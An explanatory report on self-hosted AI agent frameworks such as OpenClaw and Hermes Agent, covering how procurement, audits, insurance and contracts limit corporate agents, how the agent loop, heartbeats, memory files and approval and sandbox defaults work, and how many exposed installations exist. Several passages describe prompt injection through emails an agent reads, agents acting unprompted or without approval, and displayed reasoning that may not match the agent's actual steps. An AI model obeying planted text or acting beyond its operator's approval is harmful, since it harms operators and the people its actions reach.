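# Open-source AI agents run by private individuals, and how far market constraints reach them

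## What does it mean to run an agent outside procurement?

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text and produces text in reply to the text it receives. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, and run in a loop so that it can act toward a goal as well as answer questions. Since 2023 anyone with a computer has been able to download free software that does this. Companies run agents too, but they normally vet, contract for and approve a new product before using it, a process called procurement. A private person who installs an agent at home has no such process.

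A model by itself only emits text. The software around it, known as an agent framework or harness, runs it in a loop and supplies its tools, memory and permissions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, divide the loop into three repeated steps: planning how to make progress on the task, acting with the available tools, and observing the outcome. They do not count a system without that loop as an agent. The person who installs, configures and runs an agent is its operator.

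The model inside the framework can be of two kinds. An API model runs on the computers of a model provider, a company that sells access to it over the internet for a fee and under its own terms. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produced, anyone can download and run on their own hardware. (The publisher may still keep the training data and the code private, so open-weight is a weaker term than open-source.)

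OpenClaw is the best-known recent agent framework. One developer, Peter Steinberger, built it as a weekend project and released it free in November 2025. Users install it on their own machines and talk to it through WhatsApp or Discord, and it can manage files, check email, adjust a calendar and shop online, as Binns explains in *OpenClaw and Moltbook* (2026). Operators can extend it with skills, shareable packages of instructions and code that teach an agent a task.

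*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces an ordinary request through a system of this type. The operator sends a message asking for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The framework checks that the sender may talk to the agent, then gathers the chat history, stored facts about the operator (here, their location) and descriptions of the available tools. It sends all of this to the model as text. The model replies with a request, in a fixed format, to call the weather tool. The framework makes the call, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which next requests the spreadsheet tool. When the model signals that the task is complete, or the framework reaches its maximum number of steps, the operator gets a message with the outcome.

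An agent run outside procurement is self-hosted, meaning that it runs on a machine the operator owns or rents and its maker does not sell it as a service. One outside company still takes part in every pass of the agent's loop if the agent calls a model through an API, but none does if the operator runs an open-weight model on their own hardware.

### What a company goes through

Suppose instead that a bank wants an agent to issue customer refunds. Before the agent issues its first refund, the bank must complete its own security review, satisfy an auditor and an insurer, and sign a contract.

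The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that writes a standard for agents, tests agents against it and offers insurance on them, described the review in its July 2026 *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. The team that wants the agent first sets out its purpose, its tools and data, its controls and the risk that remains. A second team, separate from the developers, challenges that account, and internal audit or an outside assessor may follow. The bank then approves an "operating envelope", a list of the goals, users, data, tools, actions and limits within which the agent may work. A new model version, a new tool or a wider permission can reopen the decision. The refund agent would be limited to approved payment tools and a cap on transactions, every tool call would be recorded, and somebody would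 test whether it can be made to pay out without authority. These are recommendations for high-stakes uses in banking, and a small firm buying a scheduling assistant will ask for far less. But any buyer worried about security will also favour agents with limited access.

Sigman, a manager at the audit firm Schellman, writes in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) that an assessment against AIUC's standard typically takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards, helps to close them, and then attacks the working system. One of the attacks is prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as its operator's instructions. An independent auditor then judges the collected evidence against the standard. According to AIUC, outside testers are to repeat their tests of tool calls at least every three months. These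 checks don't work on an agent that leaves no record of what it did, so auditors favour logs. AIUC advises banks to keep records of inputs, tool calls, approvals and consequences rather than rely on the model's displayed reasoning, which may not match the steps it took.

Insurers want losses they can predict, so they have a financial reason to reward reliability. In *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025), Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, proposes better terms for agents that pass an audit, just as drivers get better rates for cars with airbags and anti-lock brakes. *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that a startup called Harbor plans to go further by monitoring every agent a company runs, blocking bad actions before they happen and covering the remaining risk.

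Insurance is the least developed of the four checks. Insurers have little claims history for agents, and existing policies may not fit the losses agents cause. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) notes that most cyber policies envisage a security event such as unauthorised access, while an agent can cause a loss using access the company deliberately gave it. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, judges in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that insurers' exposure to agents is largely unpriced in policies written for other things. Some insurers would rather not cover AI. S&P Global, citing the Financial Times, reports that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked regulators for approval to limit their liability for claims arising from AI. Cyber insurers, by contrast, have mostly clarified their wording and kept the cover. Trout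 (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, sees the exclusions as an opportunity for other insurers. That may be right, but a company whose insurer excludes AI can't learn from its premiums which agent is safer.

The contract settles who pays for losses. A careful buyer asks for the right to audit the supplier, notice of changes to the product, arrangements for leaving, and an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the buyer's losses. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) notes that some AI vendors offered unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. An indemnity is worth only as much as the supplier can pay, so buyers have reason to prefer a supplier that has assets and can be sued.

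### The argument that markets favour bounded systems

A bounded system is an AI system whose actions, access and running time somebody has limited in advance and can check afterwards. The claim being tested is that buyers, auditors, insurers, prices, contracts and the prospect of a lawsuit push AI toward bounded systems. Market constraints are the limits on an agent's autonomy that come from these sources.

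AIUC's founders and a consultant to the company, Trout, Dattani and Kvist, make the case for much of this mechanism in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. They argue that smaller AI vendors need insurance to win contracts with large companies, and that to get it they must put in place the safeguards insurers require. As precedents, they cite Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance mutual of 1752, which encouraged Philadelphians to build in brick; Underwriters' Laboratories, which American insurers funded to test electrical products; and an institute that car insurers founded in 1959, which went on to rate vehicles for crash safety. They also cite Microsoft's promise in late 2023 to cover customers against copyright claims over its AI tools, which was followed within months by similar promises from competitors from OpenAI to Adobe.

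"Limited autonomy" in this argument means that safeguards limit what an agent can do, much more than that a person watches every step. The central controls on tool use in AIUC's standard restrict an agent to approved functions, cap its transactions and its rate of action, and log each call. The standard includes human approval of sensitive actions only as a supplementary measure. A company can therefore satisfy the tool-use controls with an agent that works unsupervised for long stretches within known limits.

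Tomei and colleagues supply a formula that shows why a cautious buyer might accept a less capable product. They define the risk-adjusted value of an AI investment as

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation of the return (how widely results scatter around the average) and λ measures how much the buyer dislikes uncertainty. Take two agents with invented figures. A free-ranging one has an expected return of 100 and a standard deviation of 80, and a bounded one has 70 and 20. A buyer with λ = 1 values the first at 20 and the second at 50, and picks the bounded agent. A buyer with λ = 0.2 values them at 84 and 66 and picks the other. The two are level at λ = 0.5. Security reviews, insurers and contracts all act on a company as if they raised λ, because they force it to count bad outcomes that an enthusiast would wave away.

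There is some evidence that companies do choose this way. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had agents in production or pilot use. Among those deployed systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened. The researchers conclude that organisations deliberately trade capability for controllability. This fits the argument's prediction, though the practitioners' main reason was that they could not otherwise get the agent to behave correctly every time. The finding supports the buyer's part in the argument better than the insurer's. The data, from April to November 2025, are also ageing. Respondents came largely through the researchers' own networks, and the researchers warn against treating the percentages as fixed.

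A buyer who limits an agent because it is unreliable has no reason to keep the limits once reliability improves. In the formula, σ(X) falls and the free-ranging agent becomes the better choice. Kvist presents insurance as a way for companies to adopt agents sooner. AIUC also has a commercial interest in audits and insurance, which it discloses. Tomei and colleagues, who have no such product to sell in their paper, do not claim that market forces alone can protect society. A fair version of the argument is therefore only that organisations that must answer to others for losses will pay for limits and records as long as agents remain unpredictable.

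### The private operator

When a private person downloads a free framework, connects it to an email account and a model, and lets it run, nobody else reviews the installation, because the person who wants the agent also approves it. No auditor checks the agent and no insurer asks about it. The operator has no negotiated contract with the framework's maker, who received no money and has promised no indemnity. A bank would have a list of approved tools, but a private operator can add a skill written by a stranger. Pirch and colleagues judge that agents of the OpenClaw type have the broadest and "least centrally governed attack surface" among publicly available agents.

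Such a person still has something to lose, and may well be cautious with their own inbox. But the formula counts only private returns, as Tomei and colleagues point out, and leaves out harm to others unless somebody adds it. Suppose three quarters of the scatter in the example above falls on strangers, such as people who receive the agent's emails or own the websites it visits. The operator then faces a standard deviation of 20 for the free-ranging agent and 5 for the bounded one. With the same λ = 1 that led the company to choose limits, the values are now 80 and 65, so an operator just as cautious as the company would choose the free-ranging agent. A lawsuit could in principle make the operator bear the losses that fall on strangers, but many private people are judgment-proof, meaning that they have too few assets to pay for the harm they may cause.

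Work on governing agents tends to overlook private individuals who run their own. Reid and colleagues, for example, assume that an organisation governs at least one of the agents in any interaction they study, and treat consumers' agents as part of the environment.

An employee who installs a personal agent on a work laptop falls between the bank and the hobbyist, because the employer has a procurement process but the employee has bypassed it. Until the employer finds out, the agent is as unvetted as one run at home. The employer can forbid the software or discipline the employee. Its customers, insurer and contracts are all exposed to what the agent does. The employer's cyber insurance may not clearly cover the resulting losses, because an agent that uses a login its owner willingly supplied resembles cases that Claims Journal reports as hard to classify, with no conventional attacker and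 possibly no unauthorised access.

Clients can sue a freelancer who runs an agent on their work for breach of contract, as they could sue a company, but the freelancer may have no more safeguards than a hobbyist. A one-person business rarely has a separate security team, and its insurance may not cover claims arising from the agent's work. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions are spreading through both general liability and professional liability policies, and that most policyholders have not checked for them.

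Some businesses may install free agent software on their own servers and charge customers to use it. These hosts have revenue, reputations and customer contracts, so market constraints can reach them even though the software is free. How strong those constraints are depends on the customers, since a household subscriber will not send a security questionnaire. But an agent is still self-hosted if someone rents an empty server and installs OpenClaw on it, because the provider supplies only the machine and the renter decides what the agent may access.

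The clearest case is a hobbyist running an agent at home, where no buyer, auditor, insurer or supplier's contract limits it. But the hobbyist may still pay for a model, hold accounts on platforms that have rules, and live under a legal system in which injured people can sue. Does the argument that markets favour bounded systems fail for these users, or do these other pressures have the same effect?

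## How do these agents work, from AutoGPT's loop to OpenClaw?

The first agent frameworks to attract many hobbyists appeared three days apart in spring 2023. Toran Bruce Richards, founder of an Edinburgh software company called Significant Gravitas, put AutoGPT online on 30 March. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, released BabyAGI on 2 April. Latent Space's April 2023 essay *The Anatomy of Autonomy* explains that both programs repeatedly called an existing model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, to pursue a goal the user had typed in.

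Richards's demonstration was an AI that would run businesses "with the sole goal of increasing your net worth". Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, reports that Nakajima had noticed people using ChatGPT as a startup co-founder and wondered whether GPT-4 could run the whole company. A friend came up with the name BabyAGI, which refers to artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual work a person can. The first version had fewer than 150 lines of code. Nakajima was mainly an investor, new to the site where programmers share their code, and he was surprised when other developers started running his.

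### BabyAGI's list and AutoGPT's cycle

BabyAGI works through a to-do list that it also writes. Konwinski (2023), in *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects*, reproduces the project's own description, in which the script repeats four steps without end:

1. It takes the first task from the list.
2. It sends the task and the overall objective to the model, which returns a result as text.
3. It stores the result in a database called Pinecone, so that later steps can look it up.
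4. It gets the model to create new tasks in light of that result and to rank the list again.

Suppose the objective is to plan a cheap holiday in Portugal and the first task is to make a list of tasks. The model suggests comparing flights and finding hostels. The script stores that answer, turns it into tasks and ranks the flights first. On the next pass, the model writes a comparison of flights, which leads to new tasks about baggage fees and trains. None of the four steps tests whether the plan is finished, so the list can grow faster than the script works through it. Nakajima's original version also couldn't look up a real flight. According to Kahn, it only produced text, and other developers soon built versions that acted on the internet.

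AutoGPT could take actions from the start. In each cycle, the model writes down what it should do next and names an action, such as a web search. The framework then carries out the action and adds the result to the text for the next call. The design resembles ReAct, a 2022 method in which a model alternates between reasoning in writing and using a tool. According to Konwinski's summary of that work, letting a model consult Wikipedia as it reasoned made it less likely to invent facts or to let one mistake spoil the reasoning that followed.

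AutoGPT had about 7,300 lines of code, far more than BabyAGI, and could post tweets, copy other people's code and start more agents. By default, the operator had to type "yes" before every step. The operator could also switch on a continuous mode, which ran without these approvals for a set number of steps or indefinitely. Latent Space described this mode as "very likely to go wrong" and said it needed close watching.

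### Why the loops stalled

Compounding error explains much of the trouble. If a task has n steps, all of which must go right, and each goes right with probability p independently of the others, then the chance of finishing is

P = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of completing 20 steps, and about a 1 in 28,500 chance of completing 200. To have a 37% chance of completing 200 steps, it needs to get each step right 99.5% of the time. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore allows a task ten times as long at roughly the same odds. A model that looked nearly good enough in a short demonstration was thus far too unreliable to run a business.

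A stuck agent also cost money, since every pass of the loop made a paid call to OpenAI. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that large accidental bills were the most immediate risk of these programs.

The formula is too gloomy about agents that notice their mistakes. Take the same 5% error rate, but suppose the agent catches and repairs nine errors in ten before moving on. Its effective error rate is then 0.05 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.005 per step, the same as that of the 99.5% agent. It finishes 20 steps 90% of the time and 200 steps 37% of the time, with a model that makes as many first mistakes as before. (The repairs take extra steps and cost extra money, which the calculation leaves out.)

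Errors are not independent either. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half of its tasks and gets each step right 90% of the time on the other half. Its average per-step accuracy is still 95%, but it completes a 20-step task 56% of the time instead of 36%, because its errors are concentrated in the tasks it finds hard. Linked errors can also do harm, since a false claim that the agent saves in its memory can spoil every later task that draws on it.

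Agents correct their mistakes best when they can test their work in private. A coding agent can run a program, see it fail and try again, but it cannot unsend an email or restore the only copy of a file it has deleted. If a private operator's agent writes to other people, the pessimistic formula may be fairly accurate for those steps, even when it badly underestimates how well the same agent programs.

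### What changed in the models

The loop has changed little since 2023, but the models that run in it have changed a great deal. AutoGPT relied on written instructions alone to get a general-purpose chat model to name a tool in the right format. Meta researchers had already trained a model, Toolformer, to select tools and fill in the details of each call, but Latent Space noted at the time that this approach seemed less popular than prompting. Model providers now routinely train models to use tools, and they also train them on long tasks in which a model has to recover from its own failed attempts.

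METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures their ability by their time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on its newer and harder tasks. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it is now doubling about every 3.6 months.

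A 50% success rate is a low standard for an agent managing somebody's inbox. If an agent's failures arrived at a constant rate, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about four hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 23 minutes. These figures are a rough guide at best, because they assume that errors are independent, which the repair example undermines. METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, while a decision such as whether to reply to a landlord has no answer to check against. Still, a model that can often do a day's skilled work unaided makes AutoGPT's old design useful in a way that it was not with GPT-4.

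### OpenClaw and its parts

Steinberger first published the program as Warelay on 24 November 2025. It became CLAWDIS in December and Clawdbot on 2 January 2026, after Clawd, an earlier assistant he had named after Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic complained about its trademark, and on 27 January he changed the name to Moltbot, to fit a lobster theme. Three days later he settled on OpenClaw because Moltbot "never quite rolled off the tongue". A company with a legal right to enforce could therefore get a hobby project to change quickly, though in this case only the name changed.

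Steinberger announced in February, as he left for a job at OpenAI, that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. In a comparison with a rival framework, OpenClaw (2026) describes the OpenClaw Foundation as a charity funded by donations, with no paid tier or hosted service. By default, the software contacts the foundation only to check for a new version. The foundation therefore has no paying customers who could demand safer settings, and it does not routinely see what the agents are doing.

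An OpenClaw installation is built around the gateway, a program that runs continuously on the operator's machine. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway Architecture* (2026), the gateway controls all the chat accounts and accepts connections only from the same machine unless the operator changes the setting. Plant, who has documented the software's architecture, writes that the gateway starts by loading its configuration and plugins, then sets up the chat channels, and finally turns on the timers that let the agent act without receiving a message.

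The chat channels connect the gateway to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal, iMessage and a web page. Any of these can carry an instruction to the agent, so someone can use a phone to run a command on a computer at home. OpenClaw handles incoming email differently, and can send each message to a separate session (a conversation with its own history), where an agent with fewer tools reads it. The operator has to restrict the tools, because a separate session doesn't remove any by itself.

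Scheduled wake-ups, which the project calls heartbeats, let the agent act without waiting for a message, unlike a chatbot with tools. Every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic logins, the gateway sends the model a standing instruction to read a file called HEARTBEAT.md and follow it. If nothing needs attention, the model replies with a fixed code word, which the gateway discards. OpenClaw's documentation warns that each heartbeat is a full turn of the agent. Including a long conversation can take about 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that model providers bill for. At 48 heartbeats a day, that comes to about 4.8 million tokens before the operator asks for anything. Starting each heartbeat in a fresh session reduces the use to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens per heartbeat.

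The agent's memory is a set of files. Using the agent does not change the model's parameters, and The Agent Stack's *OpenClaw Architecture* stresses that continuity between conversations comes from text the agent writes to disk and reads back later. An operator can open and correct these files. If a false statement gets into one, the agent will treat it as true when it reads the file again.

Some of the files tell the agent how to behave. Plant lists AGENTS.md for working procedures and SOUL.md for character, tone, values and "hard limits". An operator can rewrite SOUL.md in any text editor, for example to make the agent terse or to forbid it to spend money. But the framework passes these limits to the model as text, so they hold only if the model obeys them. OpenClaw's documentation distinguishes rules enforced by code from rules requested in the prompt. A line in SOUL.md that bans deleting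 files is a request, while code enforces the restriction if the operator removes the agent's access to the command line.

A skill may be bundled with OpenClaw, come from another user, or sit in the agent's workspace, the folder that holds its files. If two skills conflict, the one in the workspace takes precedence. Plugins have deeper access than skills because their code runs inside the gateway itself, outside any sandbox.

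Command execution is the most powerful part. It lets the model run commands on the operator's computer, much as the operator could by typing them. With the right programs installed, the agent can convert a video, search a mailbox or delete a directory.

### One request and one unprompted action

Rudolph (2026), the foundation's community manager, gives an everyday example in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*. A man's brother sends him an iMessage asking which iPad he bought for their father. Instead of looking for the receipt, the man tells his agent to find the answer and send it.

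If he gives the instruction on Telegram, the gateway handles it like the earlier request for a weather spreadsheet, adding SOUL.md and the other workspace files to the text it sends to the model. A skill contains instructions for searching the mailbox, so the model outputs the search command, and the gateway runs it and returns the receipt. The model then outputs a command to message the brother. The gateway sends the message through its iMessage connection, saves a record of the exchange and sends the man confirmation that the job is done.

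"The Claw just does it," Rudolph writes. The brother may read the answer before the operator does. OpenClaw's approval prompts wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because they apply to commands on the host computer, and the gateway can send a chat message without a prompt.

Another of Rudolph's examples, an agent that watches an inbox for emails from the children's school, shows how an agent can act unprompted. The operator writes this instruction into HEARTBEAT.md once. At the next half-hour, the gateway checks that the time is within the permitted hours (by default, all hours) and that no other job is running. It then sends the instruction to the model, which responds with a request to read the new mail. The mail includes a note about homework due tomorrow, so the model writes an alert. The gateway delivers the alert if the operator has chosen a channel for it.

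By default, OpenClaw runs the heartbeat but sends nothing to outside channels. An operator who leaves that setting alone could have an agent that works every half-hour and reports to nobody. If HEARTBEAT.md is missing, the heartbeat still runs and the model chooses what to do. An empty file is safer because the gateway then skips the heartbeat to save money.

The email with the homework also came from outside. Anyone who knows the operator's address can send the agent text this way without a person reading it first, and an attacker could use that for prompt injection.

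### Hermes Agent

The main rival in OpenClaw's own documentation is Hermes Agent, from the company Nous Research. It is also free and self-hosted, under the same permissive licence, and has most of the same parts. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* lists messaging channels, lasting memory, scheduled tasks and helper agents that work on parts of a job. Firecrawl, which sells web-scraping tools, found that Hermes also has a SOUL.md file, and that it includes a command for moving an existing OpenClaw installation to Hermes.

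Hermes puts more weight on learning from its own work. Firecrawl checked the source code and found working code that lets Hermes write new skills from experience, edit them during use and search past conversations. As with OpenClaw's memory, none of this changes the model. By default, Hermes may save memories without asking. In its comparison, OpenClaw fairly criticizes Hermes's built-in memory for not recording which conversation an entry came from. An operator who finds a false memory can delete it but can't easily trace it, and the agent may later write it again. OpenClaw has an obvious interest in the comparison's outcome, and its reviewers read Hermes's code but did not attack a running copy.

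Nous Research also has venture capital funding and sells subscriptions, which cost $20 to $200 a month and include credit for models to run inside Hermes. Because subscribers can cancel, the company has a commercial reason to care about its reputation that the OpenClaw Foundation lacks. Whether this leads it to set tighter limits depends on what subscribers want, and people who install an agent to save themselves work may not want extra prompts.

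### Who sets the limits

In both frameworks, the operator sets almost every limit. The developers influence these limits mostly through the defaults, which apply unless the operator changes them.

| Limit | Who sets it | OpenClaw's default | Hermes Agent's default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | Operator | No prompt for commands on the host, as of May 2026 | A second model screens risky commands and refers doubtful ones to the operator |
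| Sandbox | Operator | Off | Commands run on the operator's machine unless the operator picks a container or another machine |
| Spending cap | Operator, or model provider through the account | Whatever limit the model account has | The same, plus a cap on an outside tool if the operator declares one |
| Credentials | Operator | None until the operator supplies them | None until the operator supplies them |

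The approval defaults differ most. In May 2026, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* gave "YOLO" as the default for host commands, meaning the agent runs them without asking. The July revision lists five modes, from blocking every command to running every command, and no longer names a default. Under the July version, if the operator has asked for prompts and nobody is there to answer, OpenClaw blocks the command. ClawBeat's *I Gave OpenClaw Access to My Mac* (2026), an AI-written summary of one user's test, reports that a September release displayed "Default (Full Access)". This is thin evidence, but it agrees with the May page.

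Hermes compares each command with a list of dangerous patterns, such as deleting a whole folder or changing system settings. According to Nous Research's *Security*, a second model then reviews any command that matches. It allows commands it classifies as harmless, blocks clearly dangerous ones and sends the rest to the operator. If the operator doesn't approve a command within five minutes, Hermes refuses it. No operator is present during scheduled jobs, so Hermes blocks flagged commands there by default. OpenClaw's comparison found in August that some other unattended sessions could still approve their own flagged commands. By November, Nous Research's documentation listed refusal as the default for unattended sessions that connect through web services too.

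Hermes has its own YOLO mode, which an operator can turn on with one word. Even in that mode, Hermes still blocks a short list of catastrophic commands, including erasing the whole file system, and no setting unblocks them. The licence allows anyone to remove the list by editing the source code, but that takes more determination than changing a setting, and the list still protects an operator who merely forgot to tighten a default.

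Spending caps also apply in YOLO mode. If the operator has set a limit for an outside tool connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools, Hermes asks for approval before exceeding it and refuses if nobody can answer. Nous Research accurately calls this a budget that the operator sets, since Hermes has no limit to enforce unless the operator declares one. The cost of the model itself is handled through the operator's account with the model provider.

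Credentials are the passwords and keys that let the agent into other services. Neither framework can open a mailbox until the operator gives it access, so withholding credentials may be the most effective way for a private person to limit an agent. It is also the limit that operators loosen fastest to make the agent more useful, because every task in Rudolph's examples needs another account.

A sandbox isolates a program from the rest of the computer. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* confirms that the sandbox is off unless the operator enables it. When it is on, the agent's commands run in a container with no internet connection and no access to the operator's ordinary files. The gateway, which holds the chat accounts, stays outside the container, so a sandboxed agent couldn't wipe the disk but could still send an embarrassing message. OpenClaw describes the sandbox as imperfect but says it limits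 the damage "when the model does something dumb".

OpenClaw 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, did not change this default. It was by far the project's largest update, with 933 contributors, and much of the work went into making installation easier. A new user can now start from an existing ChatGPT or Claude subscription and finish the setup by talking to the agent. The release also lets several people share a session. Vigliarolo, reviewing it for The Register in *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), objected that the sandbox is off by default, that OpenClaw stores passwords and keys unencrypted, and that shared sessions lack network and file-system boundaries.

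The criticism of the sandbox seems to me to describe the product accurately, but there is a reason for the default. OpenClaw's security guidance is written for a personal assistant with one trusted operator. An assistant that can't reach the internet or the operator's files can't do much, and a beginner who met those restrictions on the first day might well give up or switch them all off. But an agent with a trustworthy operator can still read emails and web pages that aren't trustworthy. Easier installation also brings in people less able to judge the risk. Earlier in the year, one of OpenClaw's maintainers had warned that anyone who couldn't use a command line should stay away.

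Sandboxing appears to have stayed off by default in later releases. OpenClaw's comparison still listed it as off in September, after 2.0. The summary of the October release, OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026), mentions full backups, a way to find installed skills, and updates to chat and automation, but no change to the sandbox.

AutoGPT, which used a much weaker model, asked the user to approve every step. Three years later, the best-known framework ran commands without asking. Better models partly explain the change, since an operator gains less from checking an agent that is usually right. Scheduled wake-ups also contribute, because operators don't want to approve steps in the middle of the night. Franzen, writing in VentureBeat in August 2026, suggested that organisations wanting a narrower security boundary might prefer NanoClaw, an alternative that builds isolation into the way its agents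 run. This is one journalist's judgement, not sales data, but one would expect such a split if buyers who must answer for losses want limits and hobbyists mostly want the agent to work without interruption.

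## How many people run them, and for what?

OpenClaw is free, so it has no sales figures, and nobody keeps a register of who runs it. Estimates are based mainly on bookmarks on a code-sharing site, downloads, the text that agents send to models, and installations that outsiders can reach over the internet.

The easiest figure to find is the number of stars on GitHub, the site where OpenClaw's developers publish its code, but stars measure attention much better than use. A star is a bookmark that takes one click, requires no installation and usually stays in place after the person loses interest. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw became GitHub's most-starred software project on 3 March 2026, with 250,829 stars. By late April it had over 360,000. LangGraph, a library for building agents, had less than a tenth as many, yet 400 companies ran it in production.

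Download counts have a different fault, which is that one user can add many downloads or none. LangGraph's 34.5 million downloads a month can't come from that many people. Every update and automated test may fetch a new copy, so one busy company can account for thousands of downloads. A hobbyist who updates OpenClaw weekly adds about fifty a year, and someone who copies the code straight from GitHub adds none.

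Token counts come closer to measuring activity. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many providers, can count the tokens it handles. But its counts exclude operators who connect directly to a provider or run an open-weight model at home, and the totals can't be converted into a number of people. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenClaw installations had processed trillions of tokens by April. Depending on its heartbeat settings, an idle agent may use from about 3 million to 144 million tokens in 30 days, so a trillion tokens in a month could come from 350,000 idle agents or from 7,000.

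### What the internet scans count

An internet scanner tries one address after another and records the responses. OpenClaw's control page normally uses port 18789 (a port is a numbered channel through which a computer accepts connections). For *OpenClaw in the Wild*, the scanning company Censys searched its records for pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control".

This method finds only installations that their operators have exposed to the internet, and so to attackers. Cruz writes in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a study for the security-rating company Bitsight, that people do this to reach their assistant from anywhere. They rent a cheap server and open the control page to everyone because a private network connection takes more effort. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), from the security company Hunt.io, found 98.6% of exposed installations on cloud or hosting servers.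 The method will rarely find a hobbyist's Mac Mini at home.

Sources differ on how much the scans miss. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) repeats an explanation from the security company SecurityScorecard that OpenClaw accepted outside connections by default. If so, the scans would catch a much larger share of installations. But Censys and OpenClaw's documentation both list local access as the default, and Cruz found that the setup program asks the operator to choose.

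The published counts run from hundreds to about 600,000. The lowest, recorded by the non-profit research organisation MITRE (2026), came from one security researcher's search. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* describes the company's own scans. Two of the later figures come from searches of Censys's database. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks ran one during an interview with VentureBeat, and the blog CyberDesserts ran the other for *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

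| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Count | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January | A researcher, reported by MITRE | Hundreds | Exposed control pages |
| 1–27 January | Bitsight (Cruz) | Almost 1,000 | Distinct installations over the period, from general scans |
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Control pages with either of two older titles |
| 3 February | Hunt.io (*Hunting OpenClaw Exposures*) | 17,470 | Installations on any port |
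| 27 January–8 February | Bitsight (Cruz) | Over 30,000 | Distinct installations across daily scans of one port |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard | Over 40,000 | Installations found in the first 24 hours of scanning |
| 24 March | Maor, in VentureBeat | Almost 500,000 | Unknown, as the article does not give the search terms |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | 63,070 | Installations on four ports that had answered a scan since the day before |

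The January figures are low because they date from a period of rapid growth. Censys saw the number rise from about 1,000 to 21,639 in under a week, and Bitsight recorded a 177% jump between 27 and 28 January, just after Google searches for "clawdbot" peaked.

Differences in method account for more of the spread. Censys searched only for the two older names, so it would have missed any control page already using the name OpenClaw. Bitsight's daily scans covered only port 18789, but fewer than half of the installations Hunt.io found were on that port. Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* reports 24,478 distinct servers from a search of Shodan, another scanning database. CyberDesserts warns that counts from two searches on the same day can differ by a factor of 1,000, depending on whether they recognise the program by its behaviour or only when it announces its name.

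These counts may include the same person more than once. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives SecurityScorecard's early total as 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses, an average of 1.4 per address. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) instead presents these numbers as growth from 28,663 to 40,214. Bitsight's 30,000 is a total over 13 days, so a person who deleted one rented server and started another in that time could be counted twice.

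SecurityScorecard also kept a live dashboard, and its total soon exceeded those in the first reports. Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, calls the new figure a sharp jump from counts published the same day. New users can't have tripled the total in a day, so the scans had probably widened. Penligent's *Over 220,000 OpenClaw Instances Exposed to the Internet* attributes its headline number to the same dashboard. The two figures are counts from one source at different times, so they don't confirm each other.

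The half-million figure is the least reliable of the well-known ones. Maor ran a search during the interview, saw almost 500,000 and said the number had nearly doubled in a week. Seven days later CyberDesserts searched the same database, published its query and got an eighth as many. That query may well be too narrow, because it left out unusual ports. If fewer than half of installations still used the default port, as Hunt.io had found in February, the true number would be above 126,000, which is still far below Maor's. A difference in ports could also explain most of the 53% fall in exposure that CyberDesserts reported since SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000.

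Li and colleagues give the half-million figure twice in one list, once for installations facing the internet and once for all running installations. Both can be right only if every running installation faces the internet. They also report more than 3 million monthly active users, but they group the references for the whole list together, so a reader can't tell who counted the users or how. *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*, an undated page by fanweixiao that promotes a commercial hosting service, lists 605,904 exposed installations, but the counting method is unknown.

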